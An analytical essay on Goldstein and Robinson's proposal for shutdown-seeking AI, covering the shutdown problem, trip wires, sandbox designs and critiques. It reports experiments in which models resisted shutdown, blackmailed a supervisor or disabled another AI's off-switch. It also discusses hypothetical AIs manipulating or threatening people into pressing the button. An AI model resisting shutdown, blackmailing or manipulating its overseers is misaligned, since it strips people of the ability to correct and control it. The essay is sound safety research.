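# Pamela Robinson on shutdown-seeking AI and moral disagreement in AI design

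## Robinson's work and the problem of switching off an AI

Pamela Robinson is a philosopher who works on moral uncertainty and the ethics and risks of artificial intelligence. She is an assistant professor at the University of British Columbia's Okanagan campus and has a doctorate from Rutgers University, according to her staff page, UBC's *Pamela Robinson*. Her earlier papers, listed in the philosophers' directory PhilPeople, are on ethics and epistemology (the theory of knowledge). Several are about normative uncertainty, which is uncertainty about what is right that can remain even when someone knows all the relevant facts. By 2023, when she was a postdoctoral research fellow at the Australian National University, she had turned to AI. Two of her papers are about how an AI should decide when the people it affects disagree about morality.

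In *Shutdown-seeking AI* (Goldstein and Robinson 2024), a paper on the control of AI systems, Robinson and the philosopher Simon Goldstein propose building systems whose only final goal is their own shutdown. They drafted the paper for the 2023 philosophy fellowship of the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit organisation. *Philosophical Studies* accepted it on 30 December 2023 and published it online on 6 June 2024. It appeared in a numbered issue of the journal in 2025, so other authors cite it under either year.

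### Goals, sub-goals and the off-switch

The proposal responds to a worry about the sub-goals that an agent's final goal gives it. A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, and a sub-goal is something it wants only as a means to a final goal. A robot whose final goal is to fetch a cup of coffee has to reach the café, have money when it arrives and stay switched on throughout, so each of these becomes a sub-goal. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell said of staying on, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead" (quoted in Elliott Thornley's *The shutdown problem*, 2024).

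If the goal were a chess title or a mathematical proof instead of coffee, the café would no longer matter, but staying switched on would be as useful as before, and money and computing power would probably be useful too. Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with very different final goals have reason to pursue the same sub-goals, such as gaining resources and staying on. The thesis does not require the agent to fear death. When Thornley writes that an agent "wants" something, he means only that it acts as if it did.

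Many AI systems give no reason to worry that they will resist being switched off. MuZero, a game-playing system from DeepMind, has no information about being switched off and no way to prevent it, so people alone decide whether it shuts down. Thornley is concerned with agents that have this information and can interfere with the off-switch. An agent with internet access might, for instance, copy itself to another server or make threats.

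Nate Soares and three co-authors set out the property that such an agent ought to have in a 2015 paper, under the name corrigibility. A corrigible AI is willing to let people correct it, change its goals or switch it off. Their full definition is demanding: the AI must also refrain from deceiving its programmers, tend to repair safety measures that break, and preserve the programmers' control as it develops. Thornley concentrates on switching off. The shutdown problem, as he states it, is the problem of designing an agent that:

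- shuts down when someone presses its shutdown button;
- does not try to prevent or cause the pressing of the button;
- otherwise pursues goals competently.

If the AI did not have to be competent, the problem would be trivial, because a machine that does nothing would not resist being shut down. Thornley also requires that the AI not cause the button to be pressed. The AI that Robinson and Goldstein describe wants to shut down, so it has a reason to get someone to press the button. It would therefore not solve the problem as Thornley defines it, even if it turned out to be safe.

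Thornley proves three theorems about why the problem is hard. In the simplest case, the agent can leave the button alone, try to prevent a press or try to cause one, and its choice affects only the probability of a press, *q*. Suppose, for simplicity, that the agent maximises expected value and assigns value *U* to staying on and *P* to shutting down. Each option is then worth *qP* + (1 − *q*)*U*, or *U* − *q*(*U* − *P*). If *U* is larger than *P*, the agent does best by making *q* as small as it can, so it tries to prevent the press. If *P* is larger, it tries to cause one. If the two are equal, it has no reason to do either.

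His first theorem derives this result from assumptions weaker than expected-value maximisation. The second suggests that an agent discriminating enough to be useful will often prefer one outcome to the other. According to the third, an agent patient enough to be useful will give something up now to control the button later, and a more patient agent will give up more.

### What the experiments found

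In 2026, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, published the most comprehensive test of whether real systems behave like this. According to David Thorstad's *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), they asked thirteen leading language models to solve a list of mathematics problems, using a command to call up each new one. Partway through, the models learned that using the command again would run a script that shut them down. A model counted as resisting if it still answered later problems. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted between 88% and 95% of the time.

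Clearer instructions greatly reduced resistance in two of the three models. An instruction to comply with shutdown requests brought it down to 0% in GPT-5 and 2% in o3, but only to 72% in Grok 4. When Schlatter and colleagues added that the model should comply even if this interfered with its task, Grok 4 still resisted 67% of the time. Its resistance fell to 2% when the instruction placed shutdown above everything else.

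A Google DeepMind team had already examined an earlier Palisade report in 2025, in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity*. The team rebuilt the test around its own model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, and used a stricter measure that counted anything short of immediate compliance as a failure. At first the model complied in 7% of 1,000 runs. When the team warned the model that a shutdown message might come and told it to obey, compliance rose to 84%. In the remaining failures, the model's written reasoning kept returning to its unfinished task or the risk of losing its work. The team then stated that shutdown took precedence over all other instructions and explained that complying meant running the command again. Compliance rose to 100%, and it stayed there when the team added that the shutdown would wipe the model to make way for a newer one. The same wording produced full compliance in o3 and o4-mini.

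The team also ran a control in which the shutdown message arrived only after the model had submitted its answers. All three models complied every time. The team concluded from this that ambiguous instructions explain the behaviour better than a survival drive. It did not claim that its wording would work everywhere, and it did not test Grok 4, the model that wording had affected most.

A commenter on Google DeepMind's post objected that a model that avoids shutdown to finish its math problems is doing exactly what instrumental convergence predicts. That seems right, since the coffee robot has no survival drive either. Another participant distinguished this narrow case, where shutdown blocks a particular task, from a general tendency to self-preservation that a model might acquire in training, and argued that the experiment gives no real evidence of the general tendency. Both could accept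 that the models in the follow-up prioritized a clear order to shut down over finishing the task, but the first commenter worried that this would change as developers trained models on longer tasks.

Evidence from other settings is mixed. Thorstad recounts an experiment in which Anthropic's Claude 4 could infer from fictional emails that a supervisor planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. and was having an affair. The model threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) reports that in other tests, Google DeepMind researchers found that scheming for self-preservation dropped to almost nothing once the prompts no longer stressed the importance of the goal. But Fortune also describes work at Berkeley and Santa Cruz in which Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown mechanism of another AI it had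 had good interactions with. The prompts in that work did not stress the goal's importance, so such emphasis cannot explain the result.

Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, reviewed 19 studies of systems available up to mid-2025 and rated the evidence for self-preservation "weakly plausible". The rating describes the strength and direction of the evidence, not a probability. None of the studies did well on whether their findings would carry over to real use.

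Newer models mostly do better, at least when someone simply asks them to stop. Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (October 2026), a group that includes Thornley, tested seven of them in *ShutdownMod*. They inserted a request to stop into recordings of AI agents working on software tasks and noted how each model responded. The models could check a digital signature to confirm that the request came from an authorised operator. Over 63,000 trials, the models failed to comply about 1% to 4% of the time in each of three collections of tasks. The highest single failure rate was 11.7%, for the open-weights model Qwen 3.8 27B. Grok 4.6 almost always complied, but the test differs too much from Schlatter and colleagues' for a direct comparison with Grok 4.

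In separate runs without the signature check, failures were much more common. On one collection of tasks, Qwen's failure rate was 47.5% and Anthropic's Fable 5's was 23%, compared with zero with the check. Some wariness of stop requests is reasonable, because an attacker can hide a false one in a file that the agent reads. When Biyani and colleagues planted 32 such requests, Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed 26 and Qwen obeyed none. The failures are harder to excuse when a model confirmed that the request was genuine and carried on anyway, sometimes on the grounds that its work was not finished.

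The method has two gaps. It measures compliance with a request that has already been made, so a model that manipulated its operator into never making one would get a perfect score. It also tested models pursuing goals from their prompts, and a model that had picked up a bad goal in training might resist more. Much of the concern about shutdown is about models of that second kind.

### Thorstad's doubts

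Thorstad accepts that some AI systems resist shutdown in some situations and that future ones probably will too. He disputes the stronger claim that it is difficult to design a competent AI that would shut down on request when its actions would otherwise lead to an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a comparably permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Many arguments for existential risk from AI rely on this stronger claim.

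He argues that instrumental convergence does not establish this. An AI may have many final goals, and some of them, such as respect for what people want, may count against staying on. So even if survival serves one of its goals, it may not serve the whole set. The argument also has to hold in the special case where staying on would cause a catastrophe, which would set back a great many final goals. To predict resistance in that case, one has to assume that the AI places no final value on human welfare or that its other goals outweigh the disaster.

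He finds the experimental evidence thin for the same purpose. Schlatter and colleagues ran one study of one task, with nothing harmful at stake. Most of the resistance that remained after a plain instruction came from one of the thirteen models, and the Google DeepMind team eliminated it in other models by improving the wording. These criticisms are fair, though the count of one in thirteen slightly understates the concern, because the three models that initially resisted most were also the most capable. It is also impossible to run a realistic test with a catastrophe at stake. Uuk and colleagues note that, for the most dangerous properties, responsible research may never produce evidence that carries over well to the real world.

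Thorstad challenges Thornley's first theorem with the example of his dog, which has picked up something disgusting on a walk. The dog would rather eat it than not, but drops it when asked, so its preference depends on whether it has been asked. An AI's preferences could depend on requests in the same way. A request to shut down is a sign that its operators foresee something bad, so the AI should think worse of carrying on. If it cares about people's wishes, it will also count disobedience as a reason against carrying on. In the notation above, the request may push *U* below *P*.

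Thorstad also rejects a 2023 result by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar, who assume that an AI is equally likely to learn any reward function that performs optimally in training. They construct new situations in which most of those functions give more reward for staying on. He replies that trained models generalise from what they have learned, so a model that would not steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino one.

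These replies work best for an AI that has absorbed a fair amount of concern for people. Thorstad complains that those who expect an AI to resist being switched off have to argue that it will lack this concern, and that they have not yet done so. This is persuasive as a point about the burden of proof, but it does not show that the AI will have the concern. Thornley points out that no simple formula captures human preferences, and that developers produce the most capable systems through an enormous amount of trial and error, without knowing much about what goes on inside them. This gives developers some reason to look for a safeguard that works even if the AI cares nothing for people.

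### Two ways of choosing a goal

The more familiar approach is goal alignment, giving an AI goals that match people's own. A fully aligned AI would shut down whenever people wanted it to. In Russell's version, the AI has the goal of achieving human goals but starts out uncertain what they are. Goldstein and Robinson object that an aligned goal is hard to specify, because nobody can say exactly what human flourishing consists in, and hard to achieve, so the AI would have many uses for unsafe sub-goals. Goal alignment also raises the question of whose goals the AI should match. Thornley sets this question aside by assuming that all people want the same things, while admitting that the assumption is false. Robinson addresses the question in her papers on moral disagreement.

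Goldstein and Robinson call their approach beneficial goal misalignment. The designer gives the AI a safe, easily reached goal that people do not share, and makes useful work a condition of reaching it. Because the goal is easy to reach, the AI should have little need for extra resources or power. Goldstein and Robinson choose shutdown as the goal, so staying on is useful to the AI only as a means to being shut down.

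## How a shutdown-seeking AI is meant to work

Goldstein and Robinson's design combines the shutdown goal with an unfriendly environment, which means anything that stops the AI from shutting down too soon. This can be a barrier around the AI or a feature of the AI itself. Without either, the AI would switch itself off as soon as it started. If the AI gets past this obstacle, the shutdown goal is supposed to keep people safe.

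In their main example, developers worry that an AI might learn to hack. They give it the goal of pressing a shutdown button, lock the button in a safe with a cryptographic code, and offer it access to the safe in exchange for work. What happens next depends on the AI's abilities:

- If it cannot break the code, its best way to the button is to do the work.
- If it learns to hack partway through, it opens the safe, presses the button and leaves the work unfinished. The developers lose the work, but the AI has used its new skill only on the safe.
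- If it can break the code from the start, it shuts down at once and is useless. Goldstein and Robinson would blame the developers for building a poor environment and be relieved that the AI wanted nothing worse.

They also give three shorter examples. Developers could put the shutdown instructions on a website, so that the AI finds them only if it learns to get online. They could lock a robot in a room and put the button in the next room. Or they could order the AI not to shut down, so that it can reach its goal only by learning to disobey.

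In their 2023 draft, Goldstein and Robinson wanted the AI to be able to shut down "if, and only if," it developed a dangerous capability. They included "if" for safety and "only if" to keep the AI useful. Their own example broke the second condition, because an AI that earns its way into the safe shuts down without hacking anything. In the published paper, they drop "only if" and accept that an AI able to shut down early could still be quite beneficial. Their definition of the unfriendly environment is less careful. It requires a barrier that holds until the AI becomes dangerous, and "ideally only up until" then, so it treats the condition that safety depends on as an ideal. If the barrier lasts longer, people face a dangerous AI that still has a reason to fight its way to the button.

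### Specifying the goal

Reinforcement learning trains a system by giving it a numerical reward for certain outcomes. The specification problem is the difficulty of stating a safe goal and then writing a reward function that rewards exactly that goal. Goldstein and Robinson describe developers who wanted an AI to stack one Lego block on another. They rewarded it for the height of the bottom face of the block it was supposed to stack, and it learned to flip that block over instead of stacking it.

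Goldstein and Robinson think shutdown is easier to define and reward than other safe goals. Developers could define it as the AI's use of computing power falling below a threshold, which an advanced AI might monitor anyway to plan its work. They could then put a shutdown button in the training environment and give the AI a large reward each time it presses the button. The same goal would suit an AI that runs a business and one that writes code, whereas a safe goal for making paperclips would not help with either.

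The reward for pressing the button is ambiguous, however, because pressing and shutting down always go together in training. The AI may come to value the pressing, which would give it a reason to disconnect the button so that it could press it and keep running. The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer (2026), in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, adds that such an AI might press the button repeatedly, or gather resources to make sure that the press had registered. If the AI values only the shutdown, it may bring it about some other way, such as by blowing up the world. Conitzer suggests giving the AI the goal of shutting down by pressing the button.

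Goldstein and Robinson themselves suggest building the goal deeper into reinforcement learning, using a result about negative rewards. In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) studied idealised agents that always choose the action with the highest expected future reward. Death, for such an agent, means making no more observations and taking no more actions. Martin and colleagues prove that death has the same value to the agent as permanently entering a state where every reward is zero.

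Suppose an action has a probability *d* of immediate death and otherwise leads to a reward *r* at every later step. If the weights on future rewards add up to one, the action is worth (1 − *d*)*r*. When *r* is positive, this value falls as *d* rises, so the agent avoids death. When *r* is negative, the value rises with *d*, so certain death is best. Shifting the rewards down by 1, so that they range from −1 to 0 instead of 0 to 1, therefore turns death from the worst outcome into the best. Such a shift normally doesn't affect an agent's choices because it lowers every option equally, but here death stays at zero while the value of everything else falls.

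These proofs concern an agent that knows exactly how its environment works. Martin and colleagues also examine AIXI, an idealised agent that has to learn how its environment works. AIXI can never observe its own death, so each time it survives a risk it becomes more confident that it is safe. Similarly, a death-seeking learner might give up on a shutdown method that had failed a few times by chance. No computer could run these agents exactly, and Martin and colleagues warn against assuming that real agents would behave like them. Negative rewards also make death attractive however it happens, so they give the agent no reason to prefer the button to an explosion.

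Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) argue in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* that rewarding shutdown could even produce an agent that stays on. Trainers often reward progress towards a goal, because an agent learns slowly from a reward that comes only at the end. The agent may then pursue progress instead of the goal. In their model, an agent waits in a state worth 0, passes through an intermediate state worth −1, reaches a goal worth a large amount *M*, and returns to waiting. Each attempt to leave the waiting state succeeds with only a small probability *ε*.

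Suppose the reward function mistakenly gives *M*/20 for the intermediate state. If *ε* is 1/100, an agent that keeps circling earns about *M*/100 per step. An agent that stops at the intermediate state earns *M*/20, about five times as much, though it is doing as badly as possible by the true measure. Marklund and colleagues prove that any fixed degree of this confusion between means and ends has the same result in their model if *M* is large enough and *ε* small enough.

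They point to a 2018 experiment in which Borja Ibarz and co-authors trained an agent on the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* with a learned reward function. The agent had to use a ladder to get a key and complete the level. It climbed to the top rung and stayed there, because it could collect reward there indefinitely and finishing the level would have ended the game. Shutdown also ends the reward, so if trainers reward steps towards shutdown, the agent may get the most reward by taking such steps forever.

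Marklund and colleagues did not test this on shutdown, and their theorem covers only the three-state model. Goldstein and Robinson's reward avoids the problem because it comes only when the AI presses the button. But their AI may have to do long and difficult work before anyone opens the safe, and developers would be tempted to reward stages of that work along the way. They could reduce the danger with a method that Andrew Ng and co-authors published in 1999, which adds intermediate rewards without changing which behaviour is best.

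Goldstein and Robinson concede that even a perfect reward function would not rule out goal misgeneralization, in which the AI learns a different goal from the one its developers rewarded. A commenter on the draft argued that an AI trained on many tasks would learn to press the button only in the training world where pressing it is rewarded, and would not look for it elsewhere. Thorstad thinks models generalize from relevant features of what they have learned, which gives some reason for optimism. He also welcomes proposals to give models ample experience of shutdown requests in training. For a shutdown-seeking AI, this would presumably mean training with many kinds of button in many settings.

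### What the AI counts as itself

Defining shutdown by computing power assumes there is one system to measure. The same commenter asked what shutting "itself" off would mean for an agent made up of many separate calls to a language model. A single run of the model ends after predicting the next fragment of text, so if that counts as shutdown, the AI constantly reaches its goal and nothing changes. At the other extreme, shutdown could mean erasing every copy of the model's weights, the learned numbers that define it, but an AI that uses a model on another company's servers may be unable to do that. It is also unclear whether "itself" includes a compressed version, a version with extra training, or a new model that the AI has trained.

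Goldstein replied that an AI with human-level general intelligence would need some representation of itself, and that designers could use that representation to define shutdown. For an agent that records its experiences in a written memory, shutdown could mean adding nothing more to the memory. The commenter answered that such an agent could still act, for example by writing a script to copy itself to other machines.

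On a strict definition of identity, a copy that differs in a single number is a different AI, so a shutdown-seeking AI could leave it running. A looser definition could include every version that might do harm, but the AI would then have to recognise which versions those were. Developers who could teach it to do that would have solved much of the original safety problem. This difficulty considerably weakens the claim that shutdown is easy to specify. It is smaller for a robot with its own processor than for a language model with many copies running at once.

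### Entrenchment

The second claimed benefit concerns what an AI does after it succeeds. Entrenchment means continuing to spend resources after reaching a goal in order to make success still more certain. Goldstein and Robinson derive it from three assumptions:

- the AI maximises expected utility;
- it never gives a probability of zero to anything that could be true;
- it assigns utility only to at least reaching its goal.

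Suppose an AI's goal is to make at least a thousand paperclips. The AI makes a thousand, but it may have miscounted, so it makes more. After a million, it is 99.999% sure that it has succeeded. If success is worth 1 and failure 0, the expected utility is the probability of success, so any action that raises that probability even slightly is better than stopping. The AI therefore keeps using resources until it is competing with humanity for them. Asking for exactly a thousand paperclips would remove the reason to make extra ones, but the AI could still count them over and over.

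An AI that has shut down cannot do any of this, because it has stopped acting. Goldstein and Robinson add an argument from Descartes. Anything that thinks can be certain that it exists, so if shutdown means ceasing to exist, an AI can never wrongly believe that it has shut down. It can, however, wrongly believe that it has made a thousand paperclips.

That argument needs a stricter definition of shutdown than the one based on computing power. An AI running just below the threshold has reached its goal but may still be able to think, so it could keep working to stay there. Developers would have to set the threshold so low that the AI couldn't plan.

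Goldstein and Robinson also consider an AI that wants to disempower humanity before attempting shutdown, in case a failed attempt leads people to prevent it from ever trying again. They reply that people might block this too, so a reasonable attempt at shutdown is more reliable. People who noticed the plan could also let the AI shut down.

Whether the simple attempt is more reliable depends on the barrier. The AI prefers that attempt only when its probability of success, *a*, is greater than *b*, the AI's overall chance of success if it takes control first. The unfriendly environment is meant to keep *a* low. The AI can still do the work and wait for the safe to open, but that option is only as reliable as the developers' promise. The AI also loses nothing by delaying, unless its goal includes shutting down soon. Conitzer proposes that it shut down "gracefully and quickly", with little effect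 on the world, though he admits that this is hard to specify precisely.

The goal must also specify how long the shutdown should last. An AI that wants a temporary shutdown may set up cyber defences first, so that nobody can permanently disable it while it is off. Goldstein and Robinson think this problem is more pressing if the AI has a second goal to return to. They also worry that training could produce an AI that wants to shut down as many times as possible. This could easily happen if the AI were rewarded for every press of the button.

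Goldstein and Robinson suggest that an AI seeking permanent shutdown may have less reason to entrench itself. This seems too hopeful, because even if such an AI can shut down without help, whether it stays off depends on other people. Commenters on their draft pointed out that it might disempower humanity before shutting down, or start a nuclear war so that nobody was left to repair it or supply it with power.

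A better goal would be to end the current run and be indifferent to everything afterwards. An AI with that goal would have no reason to prevent a restart. But an AI with any of these goals would press the button in training, so developers could not tell from that behavior alone which goal it had learned.

The problem of identity also has a more dangerous form. An anonymous reviewer suggested to Goldstein and Robinson that an AI might consider itself identical with all its copies or similar versions, and try to destroy the whole world to make sure they were all shut down. A narrower idea of itself would remove this motive but leave the copies running.

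Conitzer describes how a similar problem could arise even if the AI cares only about its own shutdown. Evidential decision theory recommends the act that would be the best evidence that the agent will get what it wants. If the AI helps similar AIs shut down, this is evidence that they will do the same for it, so the theory may recommend interfering in the world on their behalf. Causal decision theory would not, because it counts only what an act brings about. Conitzer thinks that giving the AI the goal of shutting down without help from other AIs might be enough to avoid the problem.

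### Trip wires

The last benefit, which Goldstein and Robinson think is perhaps the biggest, is a way to monitor an AI after its release. *Tripwire*, a page on the online forum LessWrong, describes a trip wire as a mechanism that detects signs of misalignment in an advanced AI and shuts it down automatically. An AI usually has a reason to avoid setting off a trip wire, but a shutdown-seeking AI has the goal of being shut down, so once it gains the capability that opens the safe, it should use it and stop. Its owners learn of the capability from the shutdown, without spending resources to look for it.

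Eric Zhang (2023) made a similar proposal in *Mr. Meeseeks as an AI capability tripwire*, twelve days before the draft appeared. He named it after a cartoon character whose ultimate goal is to cease to exist. Martin and colleagues had already suggested in 2016 that negative rewards could act as a trip wire without anyone specifying a condition, because the agent would destroy itself once it was competent enough. They warned that such an agent would be a safety risk and that giving it a relatively safe way to destroy itself would be a significant design challenge. The safe, the website and the locked room are attempts to meet that challenge.

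One worry is that these arrangements give the AI a reason to acquire dangerous abilities, such as hacking. Goldstein and Robinson reply that such abilities are useful for most goals, so other AIs would want them about as much, and that a shutdown-seeking AI would use them only to shut itself down. They add that doing its work should be the AI's easiest way to reach the shutdown button, and that any other way should require a large leap in ability.

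The draft suggested another remedy, which the published paper leaves out. Developers could give the AI the goal of shutting down if it develops the dangerous capability. Goldstein and Robinson read this as a goal of either not developing the capability or shutting down. An AI without the capability has already reached this goal, so it has no reason to seek the capability. But it also has no reason to work for access to the safe.

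This kind of trip wire also works only if opening the lock takes the same skills that make the AI dangerous. An AI might be good at tricking employees into revealing their passwords but unable to break a cryptographic code, in which case it would be a dangerous hacker that couldn't get into the safe.

Goldstein and Robinson concede that their design does little about two other failures. In a treacherous turn, a dangerous AI recognises that people are testing it and imitates a safe one until they release it. In a spontaneous change of goals, the AI stops wanting to shut down, much as people sometimes change their goals on a whim or deliberately. Either way, the AI could gain a dangerous capability and stay on, and owners who relied on the trip wire would take the lack of a shutdown as a sign of safety. An AI with a different long-term goal might even press the shutdown button throughout training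 if it expected its developers to switch it back on.

### Conitzer's two sandboxes

Conitzer develops the trip wire into a more detailed design, with one sandbox inside another. A sandbox is a closed computing environment that limits what a program can reach. He makes the inner one weak on purpose, so that any AI approaching a dangerous level of ability can get out. The shutdown button is just outside it. The outer sandbox surrounds both and is as hard and slow to escape as possible. The AI communicates with people through a restricted channel, such as text messages.

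The developers need to build a separate quick way out of the inner sandbox for each capability that worries them. If they fear unrestricted internet access, they can let the AI out after a single visit to a particular website. If they fear manipulation, they can let it out for solving puzzles about what other people are thinking, which should be easier than manipulating the people it talks to. If an AI could manipulate people but not get out, the developers would have made the inner sandbox too strong.

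Goldstein and Robinson's AI has shutdown as its only final goal and works because people promise to shut it down if it does. Conitzer also allows a secondary goal, such as being helpful, which the AI pursues if it fails to shut down. Developers can then use other safety methods to make the secondary goal as harmless as possible and keep the shutdown goal as a failsafe. But the AI has to rank the goals correctly. If its training taught it to complete every objective it receives, it may put off shutting down until it has finished its work, perhaps making major changes to the world while doing so.

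To make clear what the design requires, Conitzer sketches a proof that nobody would ever build a dangerous AI. He represents an AI's abilities as a list of scores, one for each capability. For every dangerous list, he assumes that there is a lower one such that:

- an AI with those scores or higher can escape the inner sandbox;
- developers test an AI between the two levels before trying anything stronger;
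- that AI immediately escapes and presses the button;
- people then stop building stronger AIs.

Conitzer's proof is by contradiction. If someone did build a dangerous AI, developers would already have tested a weaker one, seen it shut down and stopped, so the dangerous one would never have been built. This simple argument depends on the assumptions that developers foresee every dangerous capability, that progress doesn't jump past the warning level, and that the AI has learned the right goal. Conitzer calls these assumptions "rather strong" and offers the proof to show how hard it is to make the design foolproof. He notes that developers might still be lucky if they overlooked one capability, because another could emerge first and lead the AI to shut down.

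Conitzer also worries about an AI that stays in the inner sandbox for years while people come to depend on it, and then finds the way out. A discovery that made the exit easier might let older versions shut down too, leaving no earlier version to fall back on. He therefore prefers puzzles that an AI either solves right away or never solves. These should also waste less of the AI's time, since an AI that failed at first would have little reason to keep trying.

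## Manipulation, usefulness and rival designs

An AI that wants to shut down but cannot reach the button can try to get a person to press it. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, gave this as a reason not to build AIs that prefer shutdown. They consider an AI with a normal goal that counts if nobody presses the button and a shutdown goal that counts if somebody does. Suppose the AI expects to get *v* from the normal goal and *c* from shutting down. A trick would raise the probability of a press by *δ*, to *p*, but would cost the AI *χ* of its normal goal if it stayed on. The AI does better by using the trick whenever

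*δ*(*c* − *v*) > (1 − *p*)*χ*.

This is always true when *c* is large enough. An AI whose only goal is shutdown has no normal goal, so *v* and *χ* are both zero. Any trick that makes a press more likely is then an improvement for the AI, and whether it uses the trick depends only on how the trick compares with doing its work.

Goldstein and Robinson turn the objection into a dilemma. The AI may harm people while manipulating them, which would make it unsafe, or people may keep giving in and switching it off, so that it does too little work to be useful. They add that the problem extends beyond manipulation, because an AI that learned to hack might use the skill to annoy or frighten its owners into shutting it down.

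### Provocation and threats

Soares and colleagues had already warned that an AI with a strong preference for shutdown might do deliberate harm to make its programmers press the button. Readers of Goldstein and Robinson's 2023 draft added that angering people is often easier than doing what they ask, especially when the task is as hard as automating safety research. They also saw no reason for the AI to stop at a threat, since people would be more likely to switch it off if it had carried out one attack and could still do more damage. It might, however, want to spare enough people to press the button.

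Another reader replied that any AI whose success depends on people might threaten them, and that people should commit to switching off a shutdown-seeking AI as soon as it makes a plausible threat. One of the critics answered by comparing this AI with one that wants to make staples and threatens to blow up a building unless it gets $100 towards a factory. The staple-maker has some reason not to make the threat, because people would respond by trying to shut it down, which it does not want. Shutting down a shutdown-seeking AI would also stop its threat, but would give the AI what it wants. People also have more reason to give in to the shutdown-seeking AI, because shutdown ends the danger, whereas the staple-maker might take the money and carry on.

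The critic is right about the incentives. A policy of complying at once would limit the damage from threats, but it would make them almost certain to succeed, and an AI that knew of the policy would have little reason to do any work. The policy also would not protect against an AI that attacks without warning.

### Safe failure and slow shutdown

In the draft, Goldstein and Robinson replied that successful manipulation would do no significant harm, because it would only result in the AI shutting down. They dropped this claim from the published paper. There, they treat manipulation as a sign that the developers have built the unfriendly environment badly, and they argue that the shutdown goal lets developers fail safely and try again. In their example, an AI meant to make cute animal pictures starts making disturbing ones so that people will turn it off. The developers let it shut down, then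 build a new version that gets less reward for misbehaving than for doing its job.

One way to reduce the reward for misbehaviour is a "slow shutdown", in which the developers cut the AI's computing power until it is almost off. The AI then has too little power to keep manipulating anyone or to speed up the rest of the process, so it would reach shutdown sooner by doing its work than by misbehaving.

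The following example illustrates when this succeeds, using invented numbers that are not Goldstein and Robinson's. Suppose the AI values a shutdown after *T* steps at 0.98 to the power *T*, so each step of waiting reduces the value by 2%. The AI multiplies this value by the chance that the shutdown happens.

| Option | Chance of shutdown | Steps until shutdown | Value to the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
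| Do the task | 0.95 | 10 | 0.776 |
| Provoke people, fast shutdown | 0.90 | 2 | 0.864 |
| Provoke people, slow shutdown | 0.90 | 12 | 0.706 |

The AI provokes people into shutting it down if they would do so quickly, but it does the task if the provoked shutdown would come at step 8 or later. If the task took 100 steps instead of 10, the threshold would be step 98, so developers need to know roughly how long the work will take or choose a very long delay.

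The delay matters only because this AI discounts time, so it values a later shutdown less. An AI that did not discount would compare only the chances of being shut down. With these numbers it would do the task even if provocation led to a fast shutdown, since 0.95 is more than 0.90. But if provocation had a 0.97 chance of success, the AI would provoke people however long they made it wait. This is realistic, because a hard task can easily fail and frightened people are quite likely to press a button. To deter such an AI, developers would have to reduce the chance that provocation leads to shutdown, perhaps by keeping a misbehaving AI almost, but not completely, off for good.

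Developers could train the AI to discount the future, but Thornley argues that impatience makes an agent less useful, and an impatient shutdown-seeking AI would find long tasks unattractive. At a discount rate of 2% per step, the 100-step task is worth only 0.126, so the AI would do better by attempting a two-step provocation with a 15% chance of success.

In the draft, but not the published paper, Goldstein and Robinson suggested another remedy: giving the AI the goal of reaching a "happy shutdown" and avoiding a "sad shutdown", with a button for each, so that people could deter manipulation by threatening to press the sad button. But the AI would then have a reason to stop them from pressing it, which is the original shutdown problem again.

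The larger difficulty is that the AI fails safely only if its provocation did no irreversible harm. Developers can delete disturbing pictures and start again, but they cannot undo killings the AI carried out to get their attention. Cutting its computing power also would not stop an attack it had already launched from other machines.

The lesson from a failure may also be too narrow. Thornley makes this point about training an AI not to interfere with its shutdown button. Developers can penalise each method of interference they think of, but the AI may learn to avoid only those methods. Similarly, a new version that no longer makes disturbing pictures might look for another way to upset people.

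Goldstein and Robinson say that a decisive objection would have to show that an effective unfriendly environment is impossible to design. They are open to this possibility for superintelligent AI but think it would be hard to prove. They also suggest that developers could use shutdown-seeking AIs they had already vetted to help design environments for new ones. Their standard for a decisive objection is too demanding. A developer deciding whether to release a powerful AI needs good evidence that its environment works, and critics can doubt a particular environment without proving that all such environments must fail.

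Conitzer worries about what operators will do after a shutdown. Restarting may be reasonable if they study what happened and learn something that makes them comfortable continuing. But if they immediately restart the system with a stronger barrier around the shutdown button, the failsafe was pointless. Competing companies might keep strengthening the barrier to get their work done, even as the AI's abilities reached uncomfortable levels, until the AI could do serious damage without reaching the button. Conitzer notes that other safety methods based on shutting down a worrying AI face similar problems. However, the advice to fail safely and try again makes restarting a routine part of the shutdown-seeking approach.

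### The safety tax

An AI that manipulates people into shutting it down stops working, so its usefulness is lost even when the manipulation harms nobody. Goldstein and Robinson describe this as a safety tax, the usefulness that people give up to make an AI safer. Having no AI would be the safest choice, but it would also carry the highest tax. A high tax is itself dangerous because some firms will be tempted to build AIs without the safeguard, and even a few bad actors could create serious risks.

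Firms may reject shutdown-seeking AI even if it is only slightly less efficient. Conitzer worries that a company might leave out the shutdown goal just to save the short time its AI would spend looking for a way to shut down.

Goldstein and Robinson answer with a two-step plan. Developers first build shutdown-seeking AIs and use them to test whether their methods of making AI are safe. Once they trust those methods, they build AIs with other goals, such as making paperclips, and release only those. The released AIs have no reason to manipulate their users into turning them off. Developers also get many chances to make mistakes with AIs that are unlikely to hurt anyone.

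Goldstein and Robinson acknowledge that the plan gives up the trip wire after release. It also gives up the shutdown goal just when the AI starts to act in the world. The paperclip-maker has the usual reason to stay switched on, so developers must already know how to give it a safe goal. Success with shutdown-seeking AIs would be limited evidence that they know how, because shutdown is supposed to be easier to specify.

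The two-step plan might persuade a firm that worries about cost, but it would not stop someone who wanted to do harm. Goldstein and Robinson say little else about misuse. They propose giving each user a separate shutdown command as a way to control the AI. A criminal with such a command could offer the AI shutdown in return for criminal work, and nothing in the AI's goal would give it a reason to refuse.

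### Utility indifference

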